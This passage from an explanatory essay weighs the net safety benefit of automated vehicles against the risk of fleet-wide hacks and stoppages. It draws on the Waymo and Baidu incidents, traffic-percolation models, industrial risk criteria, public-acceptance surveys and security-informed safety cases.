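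Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and cars normally send 10. If a blackout raises requests to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes. The fleet can no longer clear junctions, even though no car has a fault and no worker has made a mistake. San Francisco officials asked Waymo for its actual ratio of remote staff to cars, but the company declined to give it.

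According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's lawyer had described "a small number of instances" at a January hearing. SFCTA also wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Its count of 63 cars that people had to retrieve matches Waymo's filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

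Waymo's cars performed well on average that day. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, quotes the company as saying that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. The centre also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and criticises treating each car as independent of the rest. The same criticism applies to a crash rate per mile. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

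Those changes deal with power cuts, but other conditions can still affect many cars at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that Waymos ran out of charge in holiday gridlock that July and blocked traffic for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that a storm flooded streets in the city in November, several cars got stuck, and Waymo paused the service again.

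The stoppage in Wuhan on March 31, 2026 lasted much longer. It began at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and affected at least 100 of the more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars in the city. Police reported no injuries, but Caixin Global mentioned minor collisions. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

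Baidu had still not published the cause in early September. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the hundred days after the stoppage, gives the same explanation and adds that the cars stopped on the spot as a built-in safety response to the lost connection. If this is right, the cars did what their designers intended, but a response that is sensible for a single car can be dangerous when a hundred cars stop on fast roads at night.

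After the Wuhan incident, China stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, which kept every company from adding vehicles or entering new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Authorisations resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mostly in outlying districts with simpler traffic.

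In November, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told an APEC audience that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo (2026), a car-industry news site. The Wuhan stoppage would hardly affect such a figure. By mid-2026 Apollo Go had driven over 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel, according to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial news site, so ten extra collisions would raise its crash rate by only about one per 24 million kilometres.

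### How many stopped cars break up a city

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated what would happen if hackers disabled many cars at once. The hacked cars stopped where they were, and the other drivers tried to get around them. On a three-lane road, over a wide range of traffic densities and shares of hacked cars, traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs and continued slowly in the rest.

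The density of the stopped cars mattered more than the total amount of traffic. A road closes when stopped cars happen to line up across every lane with too little space for another car to weave between them. The physicists call this percolation, and it closes the road immediately, whereas an ordinary jam builds up over time. They derived a formula for its probability:

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ)

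Here ℓ is the number of lanes, L the length of the road and ρ the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane. The distance s is 14 metres, or two car lengths with a little room to manoeuvre. On a two-lane road one kilometre long, a stopped car in one lane and a stopped car in the other have a 2.8% chance of being close enough to block it. With six stopped cars in each lane there are 36 such pairs. The chance that none of them blocks the road is about 0.972³⁶, or 36%, so the road closes with a probability of 64%. The formula gives these values for other densities:

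| Disabled cars per km per lane | Two lanes blocked | Three lanes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

The formula closely matched both the simulations and the recorded positions of real cars on US roads. Vivek and colleagues then applied it to a map of Manhattan. They closed each street at random, with the probability the formula gave for its length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions drivers could still travel between.

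At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, the network broke into separate pieces of similar size. Access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply at that point, and above 20 almost every street was blocked. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars on the whole island, the network stayed connected, but local damage could still be severe. In one run, 2,500 cars closed over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

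Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York. Vivek and colleagues calculated that a rush-hour hack of one carmaker's vehicles would have an over 40% chance of breaking up the network, and a hack of two carmakers' vehicles an over 95% chance. These results assume extremely heavy traffic. Bumper-to-bumper traffic has about 143 cars per kilometre in each lane, so one carmaker's 10% share is just above the threshold. In the paper's medium traffic, where the threshold equals 30% of all cars, that share would be only about four cars per kilometre.

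The calculation also treats every car of a brand as hackable, including old ones with no internet connection. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) put the share of internet-capable US vehicles at about 20%, so this assumption was much too pessimistic at the time. But that share was growing every year, and the assumption becomes more realistic as old cars leave the road.

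Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It places the stopped cars at random, while an attacker could choose when and where to stop them. The 2020 paper used Boston's street map to identify the junctions where a blockage would do the most damage, and an attacker who targeted those would presumably need fewer cars. The main Manhattan calculation also leaves out the jams that build up behind partly blocked roads. On the other hand, it doesn't account for drivers who mount the pavement or push a stopped car aside.

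The model estimates lost access, not deaths, so it cannot be used to estimate k. The San Francisco blackout shows how blocked roads could lead to deaths. Three badly placed cars delayed an ambulance and held up firefighters, at a density far too low to cut a city into disconnected areas.

### A campaign group's estimate of 3,000 deaths

The best-known casualty figure comes from Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group. It warned in *Kill Switch* (July 2019) that a fleet-wide hack at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people, roughly as many as the September 11 attacks. The group said more than 20 industry insiders had helped with its research, most of them anonymously. It was campaigning for carmakers to install a cheap switch that would disconnect a car from the internet.

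The number describes an assumed scenario. It depends on how many cars the attackers reach, how many of those are moving fast enough to kill, and how many people die for each car that crashes. Nobody had data on a fleet-wide hack in 2019, so the first two quantities had to come from judgement. Readers cannot check the reasoning of anonymous experts. Such experts can know a lot about weaknesses in cars, but expertise in software does not extend to predicting how many people would die.

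If hackers reached 1.4 million cars, as many as Fiat Chrysler recalled, 3,000 deaths would mean one death for every 467 cars, or one for every 47 if only a tenth of the cars were moving. Neither ratio is absurd if the attackers can disable brakes at speed, but both are far too high if they can only unlock doors, which is all that most of the demonstrations since 2015 would have allowed.

Even taken at face value, the estimate weakens the net-safety argument less than its comparison with September 11 suggests. About 3,000 people die on US roads every four weeks. If automated cars did all US driving five times as safely as people, they would prevent 31,000 deaths a year, and it would take roughly ten attacks of that size every year to offset the benefit. The result would change if an attack were much larger, or if the fleet were much smaller and so saved fewer lives each year.

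### Why there has been no mass-casualty hack

One explanation is that such a hack is too hard. The evidence since 2015 partly supports this, because researchers who got into millions of cars through web portals did not reach the steering or brakes. But many researchers look for flaws they can report quickly and legally, and stop once they have shown that a flaw works, so their results show what a few people found in limited time. A government could spend years on the problem and would publish nothing.

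Another explanation is that few people want to carry out such an attack, though motives can change much faster than car designs. Thieves want to open cars and drive them away, and blackmailers want a company that is still able to pay. Someone who wants to kill strangers with a vehicle can drive one without hacking it. The attacks so far have caused inconvenience and financial loss, which fits the distinction in the title of Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026).

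Small fleets could also explain the absence of mass-casualty attacks. If an attack had taken over all 829 Waymos in the blackout area and killed one person for every ten cars, about 83 people would have died. An attacker seeking that many deaths might find easier targets. This explanation works only for robotaxis. Vivek and colleagues counted over 40 million internet-connected vehicles on US roads in 2019, so conventional cars have been a large target for years. Their long record without a mass-casualty attack is some evidence that such attacks have been too difficult or that attackers have lacked a motive.

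The three explanations lead to different forecasts. If difficulty is the main reason, good engineering can preserve the safety record as fleets grow. If the main reason is lack of motive, the record depends on decisions that carmakers do not control. If it is the small size of robotaxi fleets, the protection disappears as they grow. The record does not show which explanation is right, and it is short. Eleven years without an event since the Jeep demonstration rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about 24%, so the 14% that cancelled the benefit in the break-even example is still well within the possible range.

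### Isolating the controls and limiting remote commands

Engineers can reduce k without knowing which explanation is right. They usually start by putting the parts of a car that communicate with the outside world on a separate network from the parts that steer and brake. A gateway between the two networks passes only the few messages that the driving system needs, so someone who takes over the entertainment system cannot control the brakes.

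This can fail, as it did in the Jeep. A chip sat between the entertainment system and the car's internal network, and its software was supposed to read messages from that network but not send any. Miller and Valasek replaced the software with their own version, which could send commands. A software barrier protects the car only if an attacker cannot rewrite it. Designers therefore require a valid digital signature on new software, or use hardware that can physically transmit in only one direction.

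Triton involved a similar mistake. The plant's controllers had a physical key that could block any change to their programs, but staff had left it in a position that allowed changes. The safeguard would have been simple and effective, but it depended on someone turning the key back after maintenance.

A second approach limits what a remote command can do, even when it comes from a genuine account. The Austin dealer's system could keep a parked car from starting but could not stop a moving one, which protected drivers even when an attacker had a working password. A robotaxi company could similarly let remote staff answer questions or suggest routes while the car's own sensors and software decide whether each move is safe. An attacker who impersonated the staff could then confuse or delay the car but could not order it to hit somebody.

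Neither measure prevents a mass stoppage. Most automated cars respond to a serious fault by stopping, so an attacker who can fake such a fault can stop the fleet without access to the steering. Designers can't just remove this response, because a car that keeps going when it should stop is also dangerous. They can instead make the car use only its own equipment to find a safe place to pull over. According to the commentary on Wuhan, a draft Chinese standard requires automated cars to do this when they lose their connection or remote help fails.

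Engineers can also limit the share of the fleet that one attack reaches. Vivek and colleagues calculated that if a city's connected cars were split evenly across 20 separate networks, a hack of any one network would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network. An attacker would have to hack several at once. The 20 networks must not share a software flaw, because the same method would then work on all of them.

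Software updates are the hardest case because the channel that lets a company repair a dangerous flaw in every car within hours must reach the driving software of the whole fleet. Sending each update to a few cars first gives the company time to notice if it is malicious, but leaves the other cars exposed to the original flaw for longer. Consumer Watchdog's switch would close the channel altogether. The driver of a conventional car could carry on without it, but a robotaxi would lose contact with its remote staff as well as its repairs. In San Francisco and Wuhan, robotaxis stopped because they couldn't get an answer.

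## Weighing rare, large losses: risk criteria and surveys

Even a perfect forecast of attacks would not settle whether 10,000 deaths in one attack are worse than 10,000 in separate crashes. People who think the single attack is worse can accept every figure in the net-safety argument and still reject its conclusion.

### Two systems with the same average

A system that causes 100 separate deaths every year has the same average death toll as one that usually causes none but has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an event that kills 10,000 people.

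Expected shortfall separates the two. It is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst years:

| Years included in the average | 100 deaths every year | 1-in-100 chance of 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 100 | 100 |
| Worst 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Worst 5% | 100 | 2,000 |
| Worst 1% | 100 | 10,000 |

This measure is useful for attacks because it depends less than the mean does on how likely an attack is. If experts can say only that the yearly probability lies between 0.1% and 10%, the second system's expected deaths could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 a year, a hundredfold range. Its expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years varies only tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Once the probability reaches 1%, the expected shortfall depends only on the size of the attack, which engineers can limit.

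Expected shortfall can also mislead. A system that killed 5,000 people every year would score 5,000 and look better than the second system, although it would kill 50 times as many people on average. Regulators therefore need the mean as well. They also have to choose the share of years, and the right share can't be calculated.

### Frequency–number curves

Regulators of chemical plants have long faced the same problem, since a plant can run safely for decades and then kill hundreds of its neighbours in an afternoon. One of their tools is the frequency–number curve, or F–N curve, which shows how often accidents killing N or more people are likely to happen. Both axes have logarithmic scales, so each step multiplies the value by ten. A regulator can draw a limit on the chart and ask for the site's curve to stay below it. A straight limit line has this form:

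F(N) = C / Nᵃ

F(N) is the highest permitted yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people, C sets how strict the limit is, and the slope of the line is −a. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if the slope is −1, and a hundred times as rare if it is −2.

If a site can have only one kind of accident, which kills exactly N people, the limit allows it N × C / Nᵃ expected deaths a year. With a slope of −1, this equals C for any N, so the limit gives no extra weight to large accidents. With a slope of −2, it equals C/N, so a site whose accident would kill 100 people is allowed only a tenth as many expected deaths as a site whose accident would kill ten.

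Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people has a yearly probability above 1 in 5,000. That is a single point, which analysts often extend into a line with a slope of −1. Dutch authorities have used a line with a slope of −2:

| Deaths in one accident | British point extended at slope −1 | Dutch line at slope −2 |
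|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a billion years |

The two lines had different legal effects. The Dutch one was a guide value, and local authorities could approve a site above it if they justified the decision. The British point marked the highest risk the regulator would tolerate, and operators below it still had to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The gap between the columns therefore exaggerates how differently the two countries treated large accidents.

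A regulator can't simply apply a limit for one site to a national fleet, which exposes far more people to risk and could also save far more. The regulator could draw a new line, for example one that allows an event killing 100 or more people once in ten years. If a fleet-wide attack had a yearly probability of 1%, a line with a slope of −1 would allow attacks that could kill up to 1,000 people, and one with a slope of −2 would allow up to about 316. If the true probability were 0.1%, the limits would be 10,000 and 1,000. A tenfold error in the estimated probability of an attack therefore changes the permitted number of deaths tenfold with a slope of −1, but only about threefold with a slope of −2.

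The regulator would also have to decide whether the line applies to each company or to the country as a whole. If it applied to each of ten companies separately, the country could have ten times as many disasters as the line seems to permit. If all ten bought the same vulnerable part from one supplier, a single attack could hit every fleet, and the combined loss would not appear on any one company's curve.

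### Should a large accident count for more?

The case against giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents starts from the equal value of each life. Someone who dies in a disaster loses no more than someone who dies alone. Suppose a regulator can afford either to prevent 120 scattered deaths a year or to remove a 1-in-100 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths. The second option saves 100 lives a year on average, so choosing it gives up 20 lives a year. Steep limits can imply much larger sacrifices. If regulators used the slope of −2 as a rate of exchange, they would count each death in a 1,000-death accident as heavily as 100 deaths in ten-death accidents.

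Disasters do harm beyond the deaths. Ten thousand casualties in an evening would overwhelm hospitals, and a government might then take every automated car off the road and lose the safety benefit for years. An analyst can include these effects directly in the expected harm, without counting any death more than once.

Uncertainty about the probability of a rare disaster can also affect the average number of deaths. Suppose experts think the yearly probability of the 10,000-death event is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average probability is 3.7%, which gives 370 expected deaths a year, compared with 100 at the middle estimate. An analyst who used only the middle estimate would understate expected deaths, and could correct the error without giving disasters extra weight.

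The better argument for extra caution is that deaths spread over time give people a chance to react. If a fleet starts killing one person a day, a regulator can stop it after a few weeks, but if it kills 10,000 people in an hour, the regulator learns of the problem too late to save any of them. This argument supports a limit on the size of a single event, especially when nobody can defend a figure for its probability, but it doesn't support a particular slope.

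Whether deliberate deaths should count for more than accidental ones is a separate question. A deliberate killing is wrong in a way that a sensor failure is not, but the victims' loss is the same, and most of the blame belongs to the attacker. However, a successful attack can frighten people away from a useful service and show other attackers that the method works. These are reasons to expect more harm to follow an attack than an accident of the same size, and an analyst can count that harm too.

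### How much safer people want automated cars to be

Surveys are another way to set a criterion. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Each person rated a series of risks from either human-driven or self-driving cars, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for about a hundredth of the current risk.

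In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. For deaths, self-driving cars had to be 5.5 times as safe there, compared with 4.7 times in China. For injuries, the ratios were 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. In both countries, interviewers recruited people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so the samples don't represent either population.

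The demand for a hundredfold improvement partly reflects dissatisfaction with road safety in general. South Korea's actual road death rate was 38 times the rate that half of Korean respondents would accept from self-driving cars, and eight times the rate that half would accept from human drivers. In China the figures were 376 and about 90. People evidently put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need to travel. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio of four or five, which is a better measure of how much more safety they demand from a machine.

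Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, used three US studies to look for the reasons behind such demands. In a survey of 1,745 people, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which such cars go on sale in RAND's model. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did. People who thought they were safer drivers demanded safer cars. This makes sense if they are right about their driving, but it is impossible for most drivers to be far better than most others.

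A survey of 896 people gave similar results using percentile ranks instead. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers. Respondents also generally set a higher bar for a self-driving taxi than for a human taxi driver. Psychologists call this "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on a machine that performs as well as a person.

In their last study, Shariff and colleagues tested whether correcting people's view of their own driving would lower their demands. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants then placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but the researchers detected no drop in what they demanded of self-driving cars. Overconfidence may therefore not cause high demands on self-driving cars, even though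 it predicts them.

Shariff and colleagues also discuss betrayal aversion, an especially strong reaction to harm from something meant to protect people. In an earlier experiment, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of itself causing harm. People might react the same way to a car sold as a safety improvement and then used as a weapon, though the experiment did not test that.

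Many people also don't believe that driverless cars are safer on average, as the net-safety argument assumes. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a poll of 1,164 US adult citizens, 70% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7% chose a driverless car. Waymo's crash record contradicts the majority view, at least for its own service. Experience may change such views. In *America meets the self-driving car* (2026), Batur and Pendyala analysed a survey of 8,567 US adults. About 72% of those who had ridden in a self-driving car would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of the rest. People who were already comfortable were probably more likely to take a ride, so the gap overstates the effect of experience.

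For the UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants discussed whether automated cars should match a "careful and competent" human driver. The share who called this a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Support grew once participants understood that the standard was higher than that of an average driver, which many had not realized from the wording alone.

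Casualty figures changed few participants' minds about human drivers. Those who already trusted other drivers thought the number of deaths and serious injuries was proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who didn't trust them thought it was high. When asked what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, and only 16 chose real-world outcomes such as collision data. The sample was small and not representative, but the result is awkward for developers who rely mainly on their crash records to show safety.

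### Fear of hacking, and a question nobody asked

Surveys provide much less evidence about attacks. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) cites an early survey of people in 109 countries that found persistent concern about software misuse. Its own analysis covers more than 18,000 drivers in 17 countries, but the questionnaire did not measure concern about cybersecurity. YouGov's list of ten possible disadvantages of driverless taxis did not include hacking. Technical malfunctions came first, at 65%. Some rural drivers in the UK workshops raised the related problems of corrupted software and lost connections, and wanted safeguards against them.

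The most direct figure comes from a 2025 survey of 2,000 drivers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany by RunSafe Security, a company that sells protection against hacking. Self Driving Cars 360 reported that 76% worried that cyber intrusions could cause accidents or endanger their lives. The company benefits from that worry, and the survey concerned internet-connected cars, most of which have human drivers. The figure suggests that many people will say they are worried when asked, but it doesn't show how they would weigh hacking against fewer crashes.

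None of these surveys asked people to choose between two systems with the same average harm but different risks of very large losses. Respondents who want a car to be five times as safe as a human driver are asking for lower average harm, and a fleet could meet that demand while remaining open to an attack that kills thousands. Raising the demand from five to a hundred times as safe would help little, because under the break-even formula it would raise the attack probability that cancels the benefit by only about a quarter.

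A better survey could measure how people feel about rare, large losses, but not how likely an attack is or whether the public's preference is fair. Shariff and colleagues asked people what would persuade them to ride in a self-driving car, but a passenger's consent doesn't cover a pedestrian the car might hit.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) identifies another gap: researchers mostly ask how risky people find automated cars, and seldom ask how risky they find the human drivers around them. Asking only about automated cars can't show which option people would prefer.

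### Fewer deaths but different victims

Koopman and Widen argue that lowering the total number of deaths is not enough. They imagine a technology that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. Each victim's family could then point to a traffic rule that the company's software broke. Koopman and Widen compare this with the law on human drivers, under which a spotless 40-year record does not excuse someone who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash.

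They also object to risk transfer, where total harm falls but a particular group suffers more. They quote the transport researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thought this might be unacceptable despite the net saving of 900 lives. The pedestrians take on extra risk from a product they did not buy. A European Commission ethics report from 2020 likewise recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if the total falls.

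Applied strictly, that rule would reject a system that saved 1,000 car occupants but led to one extra pedestrian death. The result also depends on how finely analysts divide the population. If they tested 100 groups whose risk had not changed, using the usual 5% significance threshold, about five would show a statistically significant change by chance. Koopman and Widen's own wording is more flexible. They want developers to minimise risk transfer overall and to avoid any net transfer onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups.

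Real cases of risk transfer are hard to prove. Koopman and Widen note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district has some of the city's busiest emergency services, so more incidents would be likely there even if robotaxis behaved the same everywhere. To show a transfer, analysts would need to compare each district's incidents with its emergency calls and robotaxi trips.

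Koopman and Widen's claims about what the public would reject are also mostly predictions, and they concede that their hypothetical cases are probably too specific to occur. But they still show that the total leaves out how deaths are distributed among groups, which many people care about. A net saving of 900 lives could mean 900 fewer deaths spread across every group, or 1,000 fewer in one group and 100 more in another.

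### Victims chosen by an attacker

When an attacker chooses the victims, whether this counts as risk transfer depends on how predictable the target is.

About 39,000 people die on US roads each year in a population of about 340 million, a risk of roughly 115 in a million per person. If automated cars were five times as safe as human drivers, each person's risk would fall by about 92 in a million on average. Suppose a community of 10,000 people has determined enemies, and each year there is a 1% chance that they use hacked cars to kill 100 of its members. This adds 100 in a million to each member's yearly risk. The community is slightly worse off than it was with human drivers, even though the country saves about 31,000 lives a year and the attacks kill one person a year on average.

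If the attackers were equally likely to choose any of 1,000 such communities, the added risk would be 0.1 in a million for each person, and everyone would be much safer than before. The victims of an attack would still die because somebody singled them out, but nobody could have said in advance that automation had made their group worse off. The objection from risk transfer is therefore strongest for people who already know they are likely targets, such as a persecuted minority, a prominent politician or someone with a violent former partner.

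Crash data can't show how much risk automation adds for people whom attackers might target. A regulator can check whether pedestrian deaths are rising and order a change, but a group that nobody has attacked yet will look as safe as any other. The UK's law commissions have recommended against transferring risk onto vulnerable groups. For deliberate attacks, a developer could follow that advice only by asking beforehand who might be a target and what an attacker could do to them.

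Likely targets would not necessarily be right to demand a ban, because it would cause tens of thousands of deaths to spare them a much smaller expected loss. They have a stronger claim to protection against the attacks they face, such as strict limits on who can look up a passenger's location or redirect a car. If the developer could provide that protection cheaply and did not, the lives its cars had saved elsewhere would do little to excuse the failure.

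## How a safety case changes when attackers are included

A developer can't use its crash record to show that it has protected likely targets, or anyone else. It has to argue from how it builds and runs the system, and engineers usually set out such an argument in a safety case. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, name military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power as fields that require one. They concluded that a large part of an existing safety case would have to change if its writers took attackers into account.

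### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this car can stop within 20 metres from 30 mph". Evidence is the information that supports it, such as the results of brake tests. An argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence is enough. If the tests were done on a dry track, the writer has to argue that the results also apply to wet roads or limit the claim to dry ones.

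Most claims are too broad to support directly, so the writer divides them into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. The division needs its own justification, because the smaller claims might all be true while the larger one is false. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this justification a side-claim in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They also mark defeaters, which are possible facts that would make the evidence insufficient. For the brake claim, one defeater is that the test cars had new tyres.

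Suppose a company wants to claim that, over the next year in one city, its car will injure fewer people per mile than human drivers. A short case could divide this into six smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption about failures | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The car has injured fewer people per mile so far | Crash record and human benchmark | Random: past trips are a fair sample of the dangers | Create a situation that past trips did not include |
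| 2. Next year's driving will resemble last year's | Same streets, weather and traffic | Stable over time | Start attacking, or learn a new method |
| 3. The new software drives at least as well as the old | Simulations and road tests | Random: remaining faults cause harm only by bad luck | Search for a fault and trigger it on purpose |
| 4. If the main computer fails, a backup will stop the car | Measured failure rates of both computers | Independent | Disable both through a flaw they share |
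| 5. A defect will show up in a few cars before it hurts many people | Record of past defects | Independent: cars fail at different times | Trigger the defect in every car at once |
| 6. The cars on the road match the ones the company tested | Factory inspections | Random: manufacturing errors are accidents | Alter a part or program and hide the change from inspectors |

Claim 1 is about the past, so it would still be true after an attack, but it would no longer help predict next year's injuries. The case also needs a side-claim that the six claims cover every important way the car could hurt people. None of the six covers deliberate attacks, so the side-claim holds only if attacks are too rare or too mild to matter, and nothing in the case supports that.

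Claim 4 shows how much a safety case can depend on failures being independent. Suppose each computer fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips. If someone also uses a flaw in their shared software to disable both on one trip in a million, the chance of losing both rises about a hundredfold. A third computer with the same software would cut the chance of all three failing by accident to one in a trillion, but the risk from the attack would stay at one in a million.

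### What security adds to an existing case

Bloomfield and colleagues worked through an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate. The hazards are the same with or without an attacker, since an overdose harms the patient either way. But including attackers changes the judgement about how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident.

| Claim in the original case | Change when the case includes attackers |
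|---|---|
| The device delivers its service | State who might attack and with what resources. Add claims that the device keeps information confidential and doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems |
| It will cope with future events, such as a failed component | Include malicious events, and show how staff will detect and respond to them |
| Users have suitable training and the settings are correct | Train users in security, restrict access to the settings and have someone else check them |
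| The supplied device is equivalent to the one that assessors evaluated | Consider whether someone altered it on purpose |
| The developer has dealt with hazards and vulnerabilities | Cover every stage of the device's life and every organisation involved, as well as the product itself |

These changes affect the safety case from its top claim down to its details, so adding a cybersecurity chapter to an unchanged case would not be enough. The pump example is only an outline and does not show how much the extra work would cost or how many attacks it would prevent.

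Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues applied the approach to smart devices in a later paper with the same main title, *Security-Informed Safety*. Smart devices are instruments with a built-in processor that the user can't reprogram, such as radiation monitors and turbine governors. The paper grades attackers from A to E. A level A attacker has no access to the system and may use programs that other people wrote. A level C attacker has a basic understanding of security engineering and uses public information. A level E attacker is an expert who can build test facilities, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders.

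The developer can then make a conditional claim, such as "the device is safe against attackers up to level C". This is more honest than calling it safe, but someone still has to decide which level is enough. Bloomfield and colleagues expect government agencies to advise on this, since they have threat intelligence that a manufacturer lacks. For a robotaxi fleet, protection up to level C might stop most vandals but not a hostile government.

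Safety engineers often rely on defence in depth, using several barriers that should each prevent an accident if the others fail. A shared password or maintenance laptop can let an attacker get past all of them. An attacker may also target the last barrier directly, as in the Triton attack. The smart-device paper emphasises recovery more because designers can't assume that one of the barriers will always hold.

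Security measures can also make a system less safe. Strict access controls, for example, may delay an operator who needs to act in an emergency. The smart-device paper recommends that safety analysts show that such delays are acceptable, and that security analysts show that any relaxation of the controls is acceptable. When the threat and the safety problem are both severe, operators may need a way to override the security rules.

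Secrecy causes a similar conflict. A regulator needs a clear account of how a system could fail, but *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) points out that the same account shows attackers the system's weaknesses. A developer can show the full case to a regulator and publish a shorter version, but the public then has to trust the regulator's judgement about the parts left out.

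### The supply chain and the age of the evidence

A safety case usually rests on tests of an example device, so its conclusions apply only if the delivered devices are equivalent to it. Ordinary quality checks are designed to find accidental differences, but a supplier or intruder who alters a device on purpose will try to make the change hard to find. The smart-device paper suggests buying through a random or anonymous process, so that suppliers don't know where a device will go. Assessors could also test the devices the plant will use, and check digital signatures to make sure nobody has replaced the software.

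The evidence in a safety case may also be untrustworthy. Someone might falsify a test report or leave out an inconvenient finding. A compromised programming tool could insert harmful code that doesn't appear in the software's source code. Bloomfield and colleagues want the safety case to claim explicitly that its evidence is trustworthy, with a separate claim for each organisation that supplied evidence if necessary.

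Evidence about security also goes out of date sooner. The paper's example is cryptographic hash functions, which produce a short fingerprint of a file so that a computer can check whether anyone has changed it. Researchers find weaknesses in these functions over the years, and attackers may become able to forge a fingerprint that was once reliable. Safety equipment can stay in use for decades, so a device could become unsafe because attackers have learned something new, even if it has no physical wear.

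Assessors have to keep repeating the security assessment, and an update that removes a security flaw can introduce a safety fault. Johnson and Kelly note that several major security patches may appear before a full safety analysis can be completed. The smart-device paper cites the principle that security should not depend on anything that is hard to change. Following it could mean redesigning old equipment.

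### Joint safety and security arguments

In March 2025, the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, published *Security Informed Safety*, a guide to joint arguments. It extends a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which gave principles but little help with structuring the argument. The guide uses a framework that Johnson and Kelly had proposed six years earlier.

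In this framework, safety and security engineers work in separate teams but exchange information at agreed points. The framework links the teams' records rather than merging their processes because the two groups use different terms and methods, and security teams are often too small to attend every safety meeting. Suppose the security team finds that an old password still works on the server that sends instructions to robotaxis. The link would alert the safety team to reopen every claim that relies on those instructions being genuine.

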